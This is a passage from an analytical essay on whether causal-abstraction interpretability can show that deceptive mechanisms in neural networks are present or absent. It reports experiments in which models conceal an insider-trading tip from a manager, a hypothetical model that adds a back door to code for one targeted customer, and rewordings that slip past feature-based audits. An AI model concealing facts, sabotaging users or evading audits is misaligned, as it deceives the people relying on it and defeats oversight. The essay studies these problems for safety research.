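Another demonstration shows that the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". The added sentence fixed the outcome, that the user knows how to make C-4, and the behaviour changed. The definition, applied naively, therefore implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the prompt named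 the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than fix the outcome, which is a general weakness of interventions that change the prompt.

### Does the report depend on what the listener knows?

Shkolnikov's most relevant experiment closely resembles the case of the trading program. It reuses a scenario that Scheurer and co-authors used to test GPT-4. A simulated trader called Alpha receives a tip about a merger, trades on it, and then has to say whether it received non-public information before the announcement. In one version, the manager, Amy, knows only what is in the report. In the other, she already knows about the tip, so a denial cannot mislead her. When no money depended on the answer, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher if Amy did not know about it, and Qwen's was 13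 points higher.

These averages combine very different results for positively and negatively framed questions. The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was framed positively, but only 8 for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when it was framed negatively. If the preference depended only on whether Amy could be misled, the framing should matter much less. The result is still evidence that the prompt's description of the listener can affect whether a model conceals something, but it gives little idea of how strong that effect is in general.

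Shkolnikov also varied the trader's stated goal. Telling Alpha to maximise its returns increased concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment preserved the gains, but also by 3 and 4 points when it forfeited them. If Alpha concealed the tip for the sake of its returns, the instruction should have reduced concealment when concealing the tip lost money. The utility one would naturally write into Ward and colleagues' definition therefore does not explain the behaviour. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell short in the conditions it relies on.

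A further comparison used two prompts. One gave Alpha an objective and a reason to hide the tip, and the other also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. The added instruction increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that none of these experiments shows a deceptive objective belonging to the model itself, since the objective could have come from the prompt or the training data. Causal abstraction cannot determine where it came from, because whether a network implements an algorithm depends only on what the network does now, not on how it got its weights. Someone worried about harm may also care less about the origin than about whether the mechanism is there.

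The main experiments change the prompt and measure the model's preference between answers, so they test a causal model with only an input and an output. To state the claim about the mechanism, we need an inner variable K, which is 1 if the model represents the listener as already knowing about the tip and 0 otherwise. A deceptive algorithm denies the tip when K is 0 and admits it when K is 1, while an algorithm with a plain bias towards "no" ignores K. To tell them apart, we can copy K from a run in which Amy knows into a run in which she doesn't. If the algorithm is deceptive, the denial should turn into an admission, and if it is merely biased, the answer should stay the same. Provided the researcher has located K correctly, this swap would leave the model's reading of everything else unchanged, which a new sentence in the prompt would not. The visibility experiments by Prakash and colleagues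 suggest that researchers might be able to find such a variable, at least in simple stories. If the denial did turn into an admission, the model's answer would depend on what it represents the listener as knowing. Shkolnikov calls a preference of this kind "deception-sensitive", but under Ward and colleagues' definition, deception is intended only if the listener's false belief also contributes to the model's utility, and K does not reveal that utility.

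## Can it state that a dangerous mechanism is absent?

Suppose a researcher swaps the value of K, the variable for what the listener knows, and the model still gives a denial. This counts against only one deceptive algorithm, under one mapping of that algorithm to the network. Someone deciding whether to release the model wants the broader assurance that no part of it works to deceive people. Causal abstraction can express that claim, but failing to find a deceptive mechanism does not prove it.

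### Presence and absence as formulas

Let N be the network, A an algorithm, Φ the map class and D a set of inputs. I(D) is the set of all matched interventions that take their base and source inputs from D. Write fit(φ, A, i) if N and A end in matching states after intervention i, with φ as the alignment map. Reading ∃ as "there is" and ∀ as "for every", we can distinguish three claims:

- N implements A in the tested cases: ∃φ ∈ Φ ∀i ∈ T: fit(φ, A, i), where T contains the interventions somebody has run.
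- N implements A on the whole domain: ∃φ ∈ Φ ∀i ∈ I(D): fit(φ, A, i).
- N implements no algorithm of a certain kind: ∀A ∈ Kind ∀φ ∈ Φ ∃i ∈ I(D): not fit(φ, A, i).

A single good map is enough to show that algorithm A fits the tested cases, and distributed alignment search (DAS) may find one. To show that A fits the whole domain, the map must also work for swaps that nobody has run. Proving absence requires showing that every combination of an algorithm and a map fails in at least one case. A low DAS score shows only that gradient descent found no good map for one algorithm. For example, RevNets failed to match the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, but a perfect map probably existed.

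We can prove that a mechanism is absent when there are few possibilities to check. Take the second equality circuit, where D1 records whether the first pair matches and D2 is the answer to the whole task. If we have to use these variables as they are, there are only two ways to match B1 and B2 to them. D1 can't correspond to B1, because fixing D1 never changes C. D2 can't either, because it is 1 both when both pairs match and when neither does, while B1 is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. So this circuit does not implement the original one. But a layer with n units has 2ⁿ groups of units, and there are infinitely many rotations, so we can't check every possibility in a trained network and would need a theorem instead.

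### Absent under which maps?

As shown earlier, an invertible change of variables turns the second circuit into the original. The triviality theorem generalises this. Under its assumptions, for any algorithm with the same outputs as the network, some invertible map fits the network to that algorithm. So if Φ contains every invertible map, an absence claim is false whenever the kind of mechanism it rules out includes one such algorithm.

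If we define a dangerous kind of algorithm by what its variables are called, it nearly always includes one that a harmless network implements. Suppose an honest network's report R always equals its belief B. Another algorithm first computes the false answer, F = 1 − B, and then reports the opposite of F. It has the same outputs, but it belongs to the kind "algorithms that prepare a lie". The network implements this algorithm too, even under an ordinary map, because any map that locates B also locates F, with 0 and 1 exchanged. A useful absence claim therefore has to define the kind by what the algorithms do, for instance by which inputs or swaps lead to a false report, rather than by the names of their variables.

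If the allowed maps are restricted to one class, a claim that a mechanism is absent can be true, but only relative to that class. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses about how networks store information: in individual units (the "privileged bases" hypothesis), in linear subspaces, or in arbitrary non-linear form. Even ruling out every rotation would show that a mechanism is absent only if its variables had to be stored in linear subspaces.

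The cautious choice of map class depends on the claim. Adding maps to Φ makes it easier for a claim that a mechanism is present to be true, and harder for a claim that one is absent. A researcher who claims that a network has an honest mechanism should therefore use a narrow class, while one who claims that it has no dishonest mechanism should use a wide one. But with the widest possible class, almost every claim of absence is false.

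The domain causes a similar problem. Under the formula, a single failed swap shows that N does not implement A on D, so a deceptive algorithm that describes the network perfectly on 1 percent of inputs and fails on the rest would count as absent. To rule it out, one must either make its trigger condition a variable of the algorithm or claim that N implements no such algorithm on any part of D. But those parts can't be too small, because on a single input every swap changes nothing and any algorithm with the right output fits.

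### Two mechanisms side by side

Finding a harmless algorithm also doesn't show that a dangerous one is absent, because a network can implement several. The network with the separate part V, for example, implements both an algorithm that lies and one that is honestly mistaken.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an even simpler example. They study subnetworks (usually called circuits), which are sets of components that reproduce the network's output while all other components stay at fixed values. Their toy network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and six components:

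v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕, and since equal terms cancel, the output is x2. The component v1 alone also gives x2. Together, v2 and v4 give x2 too, because x1 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x2 = x2. The subnetwork {v1} is correct and provably the smallest possible, but {v2, v4} gives the same output and shares no component with it.

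The example also shows how a removal test can mislead. If we set v1 to zero, the whole network's output becomes 0, so v1 looks indispensable. But v2 and v4 produce the right answer without it.

Hadad and colleagues prove that such a test is conclusive if adding components to a working subnetwork never stops it from working. Suppose the network fails without some group of components. If a smaller subnetwork without that group worked, it would still work after we added every other component outside the group, which contradicts the failure. One test therefore proves an absence claim, that no subnetwork without the group works. The toy network doesn't meet the condition, since {v1} works and {v1, v2} doesn't.

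They also give two requirements that together guarantee the condition. First, the subnetwork's output must stay close to the full network's output throughout a region of inputs, even when the other components are set to any values they take on inputs from that region or a larger one. Second, every mixture of activations from different inputs in that larger region must occur on some input there. The second requirement is demanding, and the disc of normal states from the earlier example would fail it. The result also covers only subsets of existing components, so it does not rule out a mechanism that would appear in rotated coordinates.

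### What an exact abstraction rules out

If the harmless algorithm is an exact abstraction, we can conclude something about harmful behaviour without knowing what else the network contains. Let N(x) be the network's raw output on input x, A(x) the algorithm's output, and π the output map, which translates one into the other. Choosing an input is itself an intervention, so exact abstraction implies

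π(N(x)) = A(x) for every x in D.

The network's answer must therefore be one of the raw outputs that π translates into A(x). If none of those is harmful, the network can't give a harmful answer to x, no matter how many other algorithms it implements. A hidden mechanism may exist, but on D it can only switch the network between raw outputs that π translates into the same answer.

Those differences can matter. Suppose a model receives requests to write a password check. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, P, which is 1 if the request is permitted. It outputs "code" if P is 1 and "refusal" if P is 0. But when the request comes from one particular company, the model adds a back door, a second password that always works.

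| Request | Model's answer | Answer after π | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted, other company | sound code | code | code |
| Permitted, targeted company | code with a back door | code | code |
| Forbidden | refusal | refusal | refusal |

If some part of the model carries P, every swap of P can also succeed, and the algorithm is then an exact abstraction of a model that sabotages one customer. If π distinguished sound code from code with a back door, the equation would fail on one of the first two rows, because P is 1 in both and the algorithm must give the same output for each.

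Geiger and colleagues describe constructive abstraction as "lossy" because it deliberately discards detail. The output map that Sutter and colleagues use, for example, keeps only the most probable answer. A model that gives a harmful answer a 49 percent probability then looks the same as one that gives it 1 percent, as long as a harmless answer is more probable.

If D is small enough that we can run the network on every input, the abstraction adds nothing to what we learn about the network's answers. It becomes valuable when D is too large for that, but then we can't check every swap either, so exactness has to be proved.

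### What a proof costs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how understanding a network can shorten such a proof. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copy what they attend to. The order of the four numbers has little effect.

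One could check all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Using the mechanism, one can instead examine only sequences with at most three different numbers and derive a bound for the others. The proof sets whatever the explanation leaves out to the values that would reduce accuracy most.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
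| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

A better explanation gives a tighter bound or a proof that takes less compute, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to assess explanations that researchers found by other means. Gross and colleagues identify the method's main obstacle as small leftover terms with no apparent structure. Unless we know how these terms combine, the proof has to assume the worst case at every step, and the bound soon becomes useless.

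A proven accuracy of 95.3 percent still leaves about 787,000 inputs on which the network might do anything. A guarantee on average accuracy can miss a single trigger, just as interchange intervention accuracy can, because one trigger barely changes the average. The method works for any formally defined score, so one could try to prove that a harmful output never occurs, but that would require a formal definition of "harmful" and a bound with no slack.

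Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a subnetwork stays close to the full network throughout a region around given images. They place the two side by side with a shared input and use an automatic verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. The networks had between 8 and 72 components, and the one for handwritten digits had 10,479 parameters. Finding a subnetwork with this guarantee took about 3 minutes for the smallest network and 50 minutes for the largest. The usual method, which tests on samples, took less than a second, but only 19 percent of the subnetworks it found for handwritten digits stayed within the permitted difference throughout the region.

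Other recent guarantees have similar limits. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers up to four layers of an artificial transformer. Its practical example removes attention heads and has 1,218 parameters. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a search finds the same subnetwork after limited changes to the dataset. The guarantee makes the finding more reliable but does not show what else the network contains.

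In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) have begun to apply verifiers to real language models, mostly GPT-2. They study sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins, which replace part of a model with something easier to read. Their example shows why it is risky to infer absence from a list of features. The strongest features for a request about cultivating a pathogen concern pathogens, but after a slight rewording they concern workplace culture. An auditor who relied on them would let the reworded request through.

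To limit such failures, Ladner and Althoff prove upper bounds on how far a stand-in can differ from the original when words are replaced by synonyms. Special training lowered the bound at one layer of GPT-2 by about 90 percent, but only two or three of the twenty strongest features were guaranteed to survive the rewording. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-word prediction after 21 percent of one-word substitutions. They can't yet combine the proofs for separate layers into one for the whole model. They also point out that a faithful stand-in can still have no feature for something unsafe, so a missing feature does little to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

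### Building the mechanism in

Another approach, interchange intervention training, puts the desired mechanism into the network instead of looking for it. It can guarantee that the network implements a chosen algorithm, but the network could still have a second mechanism that produces the same answers.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, ran into this problem with a modified model about the size of GPT-2, which had to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. Somani replaced two attention heads with short, readable programs and trained the model further until it answered perfectly. But removing both programs then changed none of its decisions. An audit of the model from before this training found that it still got 1,256 of 1,280 prompts right with both original heads set to zero, so it already had most of a second route to the answer that didn't use those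 heads.

Somani then froze everything outside the programs and trained only parameters that have no effect once the programs are removed. This training can't create a new bypass, because the model without the programs is the same before and after it. The result is a path of three connections, from the input through one feedforward part and one program to the answer. A verifier proved in 67 seconds that this path gives the right mark on all 1,280 prompts, and that every connection is needed for half of them.

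It also proved that the answer stays the same if each coordinate of the path's final hidden state changes by up to 0.01. If u and v are the weight vectors for the right and the wrong mark, a change of at most ε per coordinate can reduce the right mark's lead by at most ε·Σ|u_j − v_j|, so the answer stays the same as long as the lead is larger than that.

Somani explicitly does not claim that the model has no redundant mechanism, and the older route is still there. The proof compares only the two quotation marks, so a third continuation could still be more probable than either. It also covers only the listed prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside them. In the unmodified model, attempts to isolate a small exact subnetwork had failed. For a similar task with brackets, a subnetwork matched all the final test prompts only when it included all 144 attention heads.

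### Will interpretability ever rule out deception?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said he hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically and to determine what dangerous knowledge the models have. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, so a claim to have blocked all of them is an absence claim.

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that current lines of research will make such claims reliable for superintelligent systems. By reliable, he means something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. One of his reasons is that researchers who find no deceptive mechanism may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would have to understand 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent to rule one out. He says he used to believe the opposite and is not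 very confident in his forecast, particularly if AI systems end up doing much of the future research. He also thinks tests of outward behaviour are no more reliable, since a capable deceptive system can say whatever people want to hear.

A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggests that researchers who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. This would replace the claim that a mechanism is absent with a claim about a system people had built themselves, much as Somani did with a single task. Another commenter replies that existing explanations capture at most 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models they describe. A stand-in can also carry information its labels don't mention, for instance in the exact values of its activations. The suggestion is sound in principle,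 but it needs a much stricter standard of understanding than researchers use today.

In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and he doesn't expect anything else to either. He recommends combining methods that each add some confidence, including simple probes. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) explains that his team at Google DeepMind has given up trying to understand models completely and now favours methods it can check on concrete tasks with today's models. Hadad and colleagues are more optimistic about proofs and expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

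## Does choosing the variables bring in human concepts?

To test a network for a deceptive or honest mechanism, someone first has to write that mechanism down as variables and functions, using concepts they already have. How much those concepts shape the result depends on which choice we look at and on whether the variables concern numbers or what people think.

### Seven choices

Take the carry digit, which Mueller and colleagues include in their benchmark. If the numbers are 10a + b and 10c + d, the algorithm is

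carry = 1 if b + d > 9, and 0 otherwise

answer = 10(a + c + carry) + (b + d) mod 10,

where "mod 10" keeps only the last digit.

We can compare this with an invented variable M, which is 1 if the user is being misled and 0 otherwise. The table lists what a person has to choose in each case.

| Choice | Carry digit | "The user is being misled" |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and their values | A formula defines the carry | Someone has to rule on half-truths, jokes and fiction |
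| Functions between variables | Arithmetic | A guess about what the model does when M is 1 |
| Inputs and pairs of inputs | Any two-digit sums, including pairs with different carries | Conversations that someone considers realistic and varied enough |
| Output map | Read off the number | Someone decides which replies count as equivalent |
| Labels that supervise the search | A program computes them | People who have the concept supply them |
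| Map class | Rotations, linear maps or others | The same options |
| Name of what the search finds | The formula can replace the name | The name may claim more than the labels support |

The map class is the only choice that is purely mathematical in both columns. Any reasons for preferring rotations, good or bad, concern how networks store information rather than what people mean.

Choosing pairs takes some care even in arithmetic. Two sums drawn at random have the same carry about half the time, and in those cases a swap that does nothing passes the test. Mueller and colleagues warn that simple ways of sampling pairs can leave out crucial cases. They also discard every input that the model gets wrong. A program can identify wrong answers to sums, but someone would have to decide what counts as a correct reply from M.

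A variable can have a mathematical definition and still reflect a human choice. Researchers thought of the carry because schools teach people to add that way. One can also add 27 and 64 by going from 27 to 87 and then to 91, without computing a carry from the last digits alone. Unlike M, the carry has a value that a program can compute for any new sum without consulting anyone.

### The case that the formalism is neutral

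The definition of abstraction, as Sutter and colleagues state it for their triviality theorem, refers only to sets and functions, not to people. Giving B1 an arbitrary name would not change the result of any test of the equality circuit.

Lorenz and Tull describe the aim of interpretability as relating an obscure network to a model that humans can interpret. This aim limits which algorithms researchers propose, but whether the abstraction relation holds does not depend on whether anyone can understand the algorithm.

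A natural human concept can also fail the test. With distributed alignment search (DAS), the best layer for the carry digit had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 35 percent in Gemma-2 and 65 percent in Llama-3.1. The best layer for the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions reached 88 percent in Gemma-2 and 84 percent in Llama-3.1. If DAS with rotations simply imposed the researchers' concepts on the network, the carry digit should have scored higher.

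### The case that it is not

A test result gives information only about the proposed algorithm. A low score for the carry in addition, for example, doesn't reveal what the model computes instead. Mueller and colleagues note that a language model's concepts may have no relation to those a person uses for the same task. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, point out that people can propose an algorithm for two-digit addition because they have mastered it. People can't do the same for a network that predicts how proteins fold, because they don't fully understand the problem.

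Geiger, Harding and Icard give a reason to expect some overlap between our concepts and a network's. People and neural networks both seem to favour compact solutions, so the principles that let us describe a task briefly may resemble those that a good learner uses to solve it. This makes human concepts reasonable first guesses, though the argument doesn't help with tasks that people can't describe briefly.

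A failed hypothesis can also lead researchers to a better one, as when Li and colleagues discovered the missing variable "o1 and o2". But they had put that combination into the task, so they already had words for it. In a less artificial task, they might not have had words for the missing variable.

A pass can also mislead, because a supervised search can assemble the proposed concept from unrelated parts, as it did with the rule that a subject's gender determines the number of the verb. Sutter and colleagues describe a feature as having two sides: how its value depends on the input, and how the output depends on its value. The researcher specifies both sides, then searches for a map that connects them.

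Judging such a connection to be spurious also involves human concepts. Sutter and colleagues accept two signs that a connection is spurious. One depends on whether two directions interact, which can be measured without knowing what either stands for. The other is that the concepts are unrelated, and recognising that gender and verb number are unrelated requires some knowledge of grammar.

Several algorithms often pass the test for the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed "exactly one of the two inputs is 1". This can be built from simpler steps in many ways, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found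 159 ways to match one or the other to the network's units with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

They then trained networks of different sizes on simple logical functions. Among networks with any perfect match, the median number of matches rose from 8 with two units per hidden layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match. These counts treat the same algorithm in different units as a separate explanation, so they are inflated if some units just copy others. The networks are also tiny, and larger ones may behave differently.

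When several explanations pass the test, researchers need another criterion to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest did not narrow the explanations to one. They mention psychological research on people's preference for a single coherent explanation. A researcher who stops at the first algorithm that makes sense is following that preference. Researchers may not need a unique explanation if their goal is to predict or control the network. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

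Whether an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network under a given map does not depend on who proposed it. But a field's accumulated results still reflect people's ideas and preferences, because they cover only the hypotheses that somebody thought of and liked enough to test.

### Meaning from the edges

Even if a variable passes, we can still ask what makes it a variable for sameness and not just a number that changes at certain times. Geiger, Harding and Icard's answer falls between the two readings. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings. An inner variable then gets its content from its causal role, meaning which inputs affect it and what it affects. A network part that matches the variable inherits that content.

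In the equality circuit, suppose A1 and A2 stand for shapes, A3 and A4 stand for faces (1 for smiling, 0 for frowning), and C = 1 means "yes, the pairs are alike". B2 is 1 when A3 equals A4, and the circuit uses it to compute C, so B2 means "the two faces have the same expression" without anyone having to label it separately. In the hand-built network, h3 and h4 together have that meaning.

Changing the meaning of one input can change the meaning of the variables computed from it. Suppose that for A4 alone, 1 means frowning and 0 means smiling. B2 = 1 then means that the expressions differ rather than match, and C = 1 means that the pairs are not alike. The functions and the result of every swap stay the same, so causal abstraction can't be used to choose between the two readings, though anyone who knows what the pictures show can choose immediately.

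The range of tested inputs also matters. If a child can compare faces but not arrows, Geiger, Harding and Icard would conclude that her inner variable represents at most sameness within a limited domain. Adding outputs with known meanings should narrow the possibilities further. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of perfect matches fell, but going beyond four functions did not reduce it significantly further.

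This account has the same weakness as the definition of implementation it relies on. The more maps we allow, the more contents we find. In the second equality circuit, no set of states can by itself represent "the two shapes are the same", so Geiger, Harding and Icard attach that content to an operation instead, the rewiring of D1 and D2.

### The same idea applied to deception

Suppose a delivery company's chatbot has access to a record which says that a parcel is lost, and a customer asks where it is. Here are four possible replies, with a judgement about each:

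| Reply | Contradicts the record? | Misleads the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| "It will arrive tomorrow." | yes | yes |
| "It left our warehouse on Monday." | no | yes |
| "Pirates have it." | yes | no |
| "We have lost it." | no | no |

The second reply is true, but most customers would conclude that the parcel is on its way. The third is a bad joke that nobody would believe.

Suppose the chatbot drafts a reply, and some inner variable determines whether it adds a correction before sending it. If researchers test only the first and last replies, "contradicts the record" and "misleads the customer" have the same value every time. Both names then fit the variable equally well, because every swap has the same result under either. The middle two replies can distinguish between the names. If swapping in the variable's value from the warehouse reply makes the chatbot add a correction, and swapping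 in its value from the joke doesn't, the variable's causal role fits "misleads the customer" better. But researchers have to think of including those replies and know how customers would understand them.

The equality task did not need human judgement to define its middle variable, because a program can compute whether two inputs are the same once we know what the inputs are. Whether a customer is misled depends on the reply, the facts and what the customer comes to believe, and that belief is neither an input nor an output of the network. Judging this requires knowing both what the words mean and what people tend to infer from them, so human judgement is needed to define the middle variable as well as the inputs and outputs.

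A defender of the account could extend the boundary to include the customer. The researchers could ask customers afterwards where they think the parcel is, and compare their answers with the record. This improves the method by replacing the judge's opinion with a measurement, but the labels still come from people.

### What could a system with no model of people do?

This suggests that it might be useful to give part of the work of checking a network to a system with no knowledge of people, since such a system would be poorly equipped to manipulate them.

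For the carry digit, such a system could carry out every step after the proposal. The two formulas let it generate inputs, compute the labels and work out the expected answer after each swap. It could then search for a map, measure IIA, look for groups of inputs on which the map fails, and compare map classes. DAS already works this way, since gradient descent doesn't use the concept of a carry.

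The search could also do all this for M if people supplied the data, treating the labels as arbitrary zeros and ones. But besides a label for each conversation, it needs a specification of what the chatbot should say after a swap, for example when its original reply is "We have lost it" and the value of M is swapped in from a conversation in which the customer was misled. For addition, the formula gives the new answer, but here someone has to write the expected reply or decide that only the presence of a correction matters. That decision is part of the output map, and it too depends on what the researchers mean by "misled".

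In a small experiment reported in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026), an artificial network learned about itself without any human labels. It disturbed its own parts, singly and in pairs, and learned to predict the effects of disturbances it had not tried. Increasing the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 cut the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The network learned which parts could stand in for each other without receiving the label "redundant", although it did not reliably learn which parts worked only in combination. Tomaszewski notes that a model learned this way need not be in terms that people understand. Its predictions are about the network's parts, so it does not provide a way to arrive at a concept like M.

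One of several possible objections to this division is that checking a hypothesis includes checking that its name is accurate. A system that has only the labels can't detect that the test set contains no half-truths, so it can confirm that the variable fits the data but not that it concerns being misled. A human auditor who sees only the same labels has the same limitation. But an auditor who has the concept can ask for other cases, which is a large part of an audit's value.

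It is also unclear which concepts need human labels. Prakash and colleagues studied beliefs using stories built on the same pattern, so a program can work out what each character knows. Ward and colleagues define intention mathematically, given an agent's utilities and its model of the world. Definitions like these reduce a concept about people to simpler ones, which a program may be able to handle in a restricted setting. In an open conversation, though, someone still has to judge what each person noticed.

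Geiger, Harding and Icard set aside the question of how inputs and outputs get their meanings, and do not claim that causal role is all there is to content. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, tied computation to meaning with his slogan "no computation without representation". On a view like his, only meaningful operations on representations might count as legitimate interventions. A system would then need some account of meaning to determine which swaps to run, even for addition.

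Finally, a language model could supply the labels instead of a person. That may work well, but the model can recognise misleading replies only because it has learned from human writing how people understand them. A developer who wanted a checker with no model of people would then depend on a second system that has one, and would have to find out whether that system labels replies honestly.

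## Can the variables be found without anyone proposing them?

For a task that people don't fully understand, such as predicting how proteins fold, nobody can propose an algorithm to test. Saulus and colleagues therefore try to learn the high-level variables from recordings of the network. They look for bottlenecks, where many neurons influence many others only through a few quantities, and treat those quantities as candidates for the algorithm's variables.

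### One factor in place of four connections

Take four neurons, where X1 and X2 each influence both X3 and X4. We can write these influences as a matrix A, with a 1 wherever the neuron in the row directly influences the neuron in the column:

```
         X1  X2  X3  X4
    X1    0   0   1   1
A = X2    0   0   1   1
    X3    0   0   0   0
    X4    0   0   0   0
```

The rows for X1 and X2 are the same, so a single hidden factor Z can carry all four influences. X1 and X2 feed into Z, and Z feeds into X3 and X4. The column Q = (1, 1, 0, 0) lists the neurons that feed Z, and R = (0, 0, 1, 1) lists the neurons that Z feeds. With several factors, Q and R have one column per factor k, and they must satisfy

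A_ij = 1 exactly when Q_ik = 1 and R_jk = 1 for at least one k.

Here the factor doesn't reduce the number of connections, because its two incoming and two outgoing connections replace only four. With 30 neurons on each side, 60 connections would replace 900.

The matrix records only which neurons influence which, but a factor must also carry enough information to compute the neurons that depend on it. Suppose X3 = 2(X1 + X2) and X4 = 5 − (X1 + X2). Then Z = X1 + X2 is enough to compute both. If X4 were X1 − X2 instead, the matrix would be the same, but Z would no longer determine X4. The method therefore has to learn functions as well as connections.

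### From factors to an abstraction

We can get an algorithm with two variables by adding a second factor, W = X3 + X4, which feeds some later neurons. Since X3 is 2Z and X4 is 5 − Z, we can compute W directly from Z as Z + 5. In the resulting high-level model, Z determines W and the neurons no longer appear. For example, if X1 is 1 and X2 is 2, then Z is 3, X3 is 6, X4 is 2 and W is 8.

Fixing X3 at 10 leaves X4 at 2 in the network, so W becomes 12. In the high-level model, the same intervention changes the function for W to 10 + (5 − Z), which also gives 12. Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors form a causal abstraction of the network if the neurons influence one another only through the factors, without loops, and outside randomness reaches only the neurons. The match holds for every probability distribution over the outside conditions, as Beckers and Halpern require.

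This allows one neuron to feed several factors, whereas constructive abstraction requires a separate group of neurons for each variable. An earlier unsupervised method, by Zhu and co-authors, let each neuron feed only one factor and assumed that all the functions were linear. But the theorem starts from interventions on neurons, and it does not guarantee that one can set a factor to any chosen value without changing the others.

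### Why the factors need anchors

Different sets of factors can produce the same matrix. Suppose there are three early neurons and three late ones, and each early neuron influences every late one except the one opposite it:

```
0  1  1
1  0  1
1  1  0
```

We could use one factor per early neuron, with each factor taking input from its neuron and feeding two late ones. Or we could use one factor per late neuron, with each factor taking input from two early neurons and feeding its late neuron. Both solutions have three factors and reproduce every connection, but they divide the computation differently.

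Saulus and colleagues exclude such cases with the anchor assumption. Every factor must have an in-anchor, a neuron that feeds that factor and no other, and an out-anchor, a neuron that only that factor feeds. In the example, the factors for early neurons have no out-anchors and the factors for late neurons have no in-anchors, so neither solution satisfies the assumption.

When the assumption holds, A determines the factors uniquely, apart from their order. An in-anchor's row lists exactly the neurons that its factor feeds. A neuron that feeds several factors has a longer row, which combines their lists. Ignoring empty rows, the in-anchors are therefore the neurons whose rows contain no smaller row. The same method applied to the columns finds the out-anchors, so nobody has to know beforehand which neurons are the anchors.

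This determines the connections but not the values. For example, we could replace Z by its cube, as long as the functions that use Z take the cube root first. If we also require each factor to be a weighted sum of neurons, we can change it only by rescaling it or adding a constant.

The idea comes from the automatic sorting of texts by topic, where an anchor is a word that belongs to only one topic. Saulus and colleagues consider it plausible that a large network has a few neurons devoted to each concept, even if most neurons contribute to many. This assumption is much weaker than requiring every neuron to have a single meaning, but it is still an assumption about networks whose concepts nobody knows.

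### What the experiments recovered

In practice the researcher doesn't know the factors or their functions. The method uses recordings of the neurons from ordinary runs and from runs with some neurons fixed at chosen values. The researcher chooses the number of factors, and gradient descent learns, for each neuron and factor, whether the neuron feeds the factor, the factor feeds the neuron, or neither. At the same time it learns the functions, so that the factors predict the recorded activations as well as possible. Constraints rule out loops and factors without anchors, and limit the number of connections.

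Saulus and colleagues first tried this on simulated systems with up to 128 neurons and 8 known factors, all built to have anchors. They measured the correlation between the learned factors and the true ones, where 1 is perfect. Across the 13 settings in which the theory allows a perfect score, the average was 0.83. As a baseline, they scored random rotations of the true factors, which keep the same information but mix the factors together. In six of the settings, the rotated factors scored between 0.64 and 0.70, and the learned ones between 0.73 and 0.93. The method recovers something close to the individual factors, but not reliably, even when its assumptions hold. When all the functions were non-linear, the average correlation fell to 0.63, as the theory predicts.

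They then turned to real, though small, networks. They trained five networks, each with three hidden layers of 32 units, to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. A person would check whether the last digit is even and whether the sum of the digits is divisible by 3. The method searched the 96 hidden units for three factors, which Saulus and colleagues compared with several properties of the number. These are the average scores of the best-matching factor, where 0 means unrelated:

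| Property of the number | Linear correlation | Dependence of any form |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 (the answer) | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (irrelevant to the task) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

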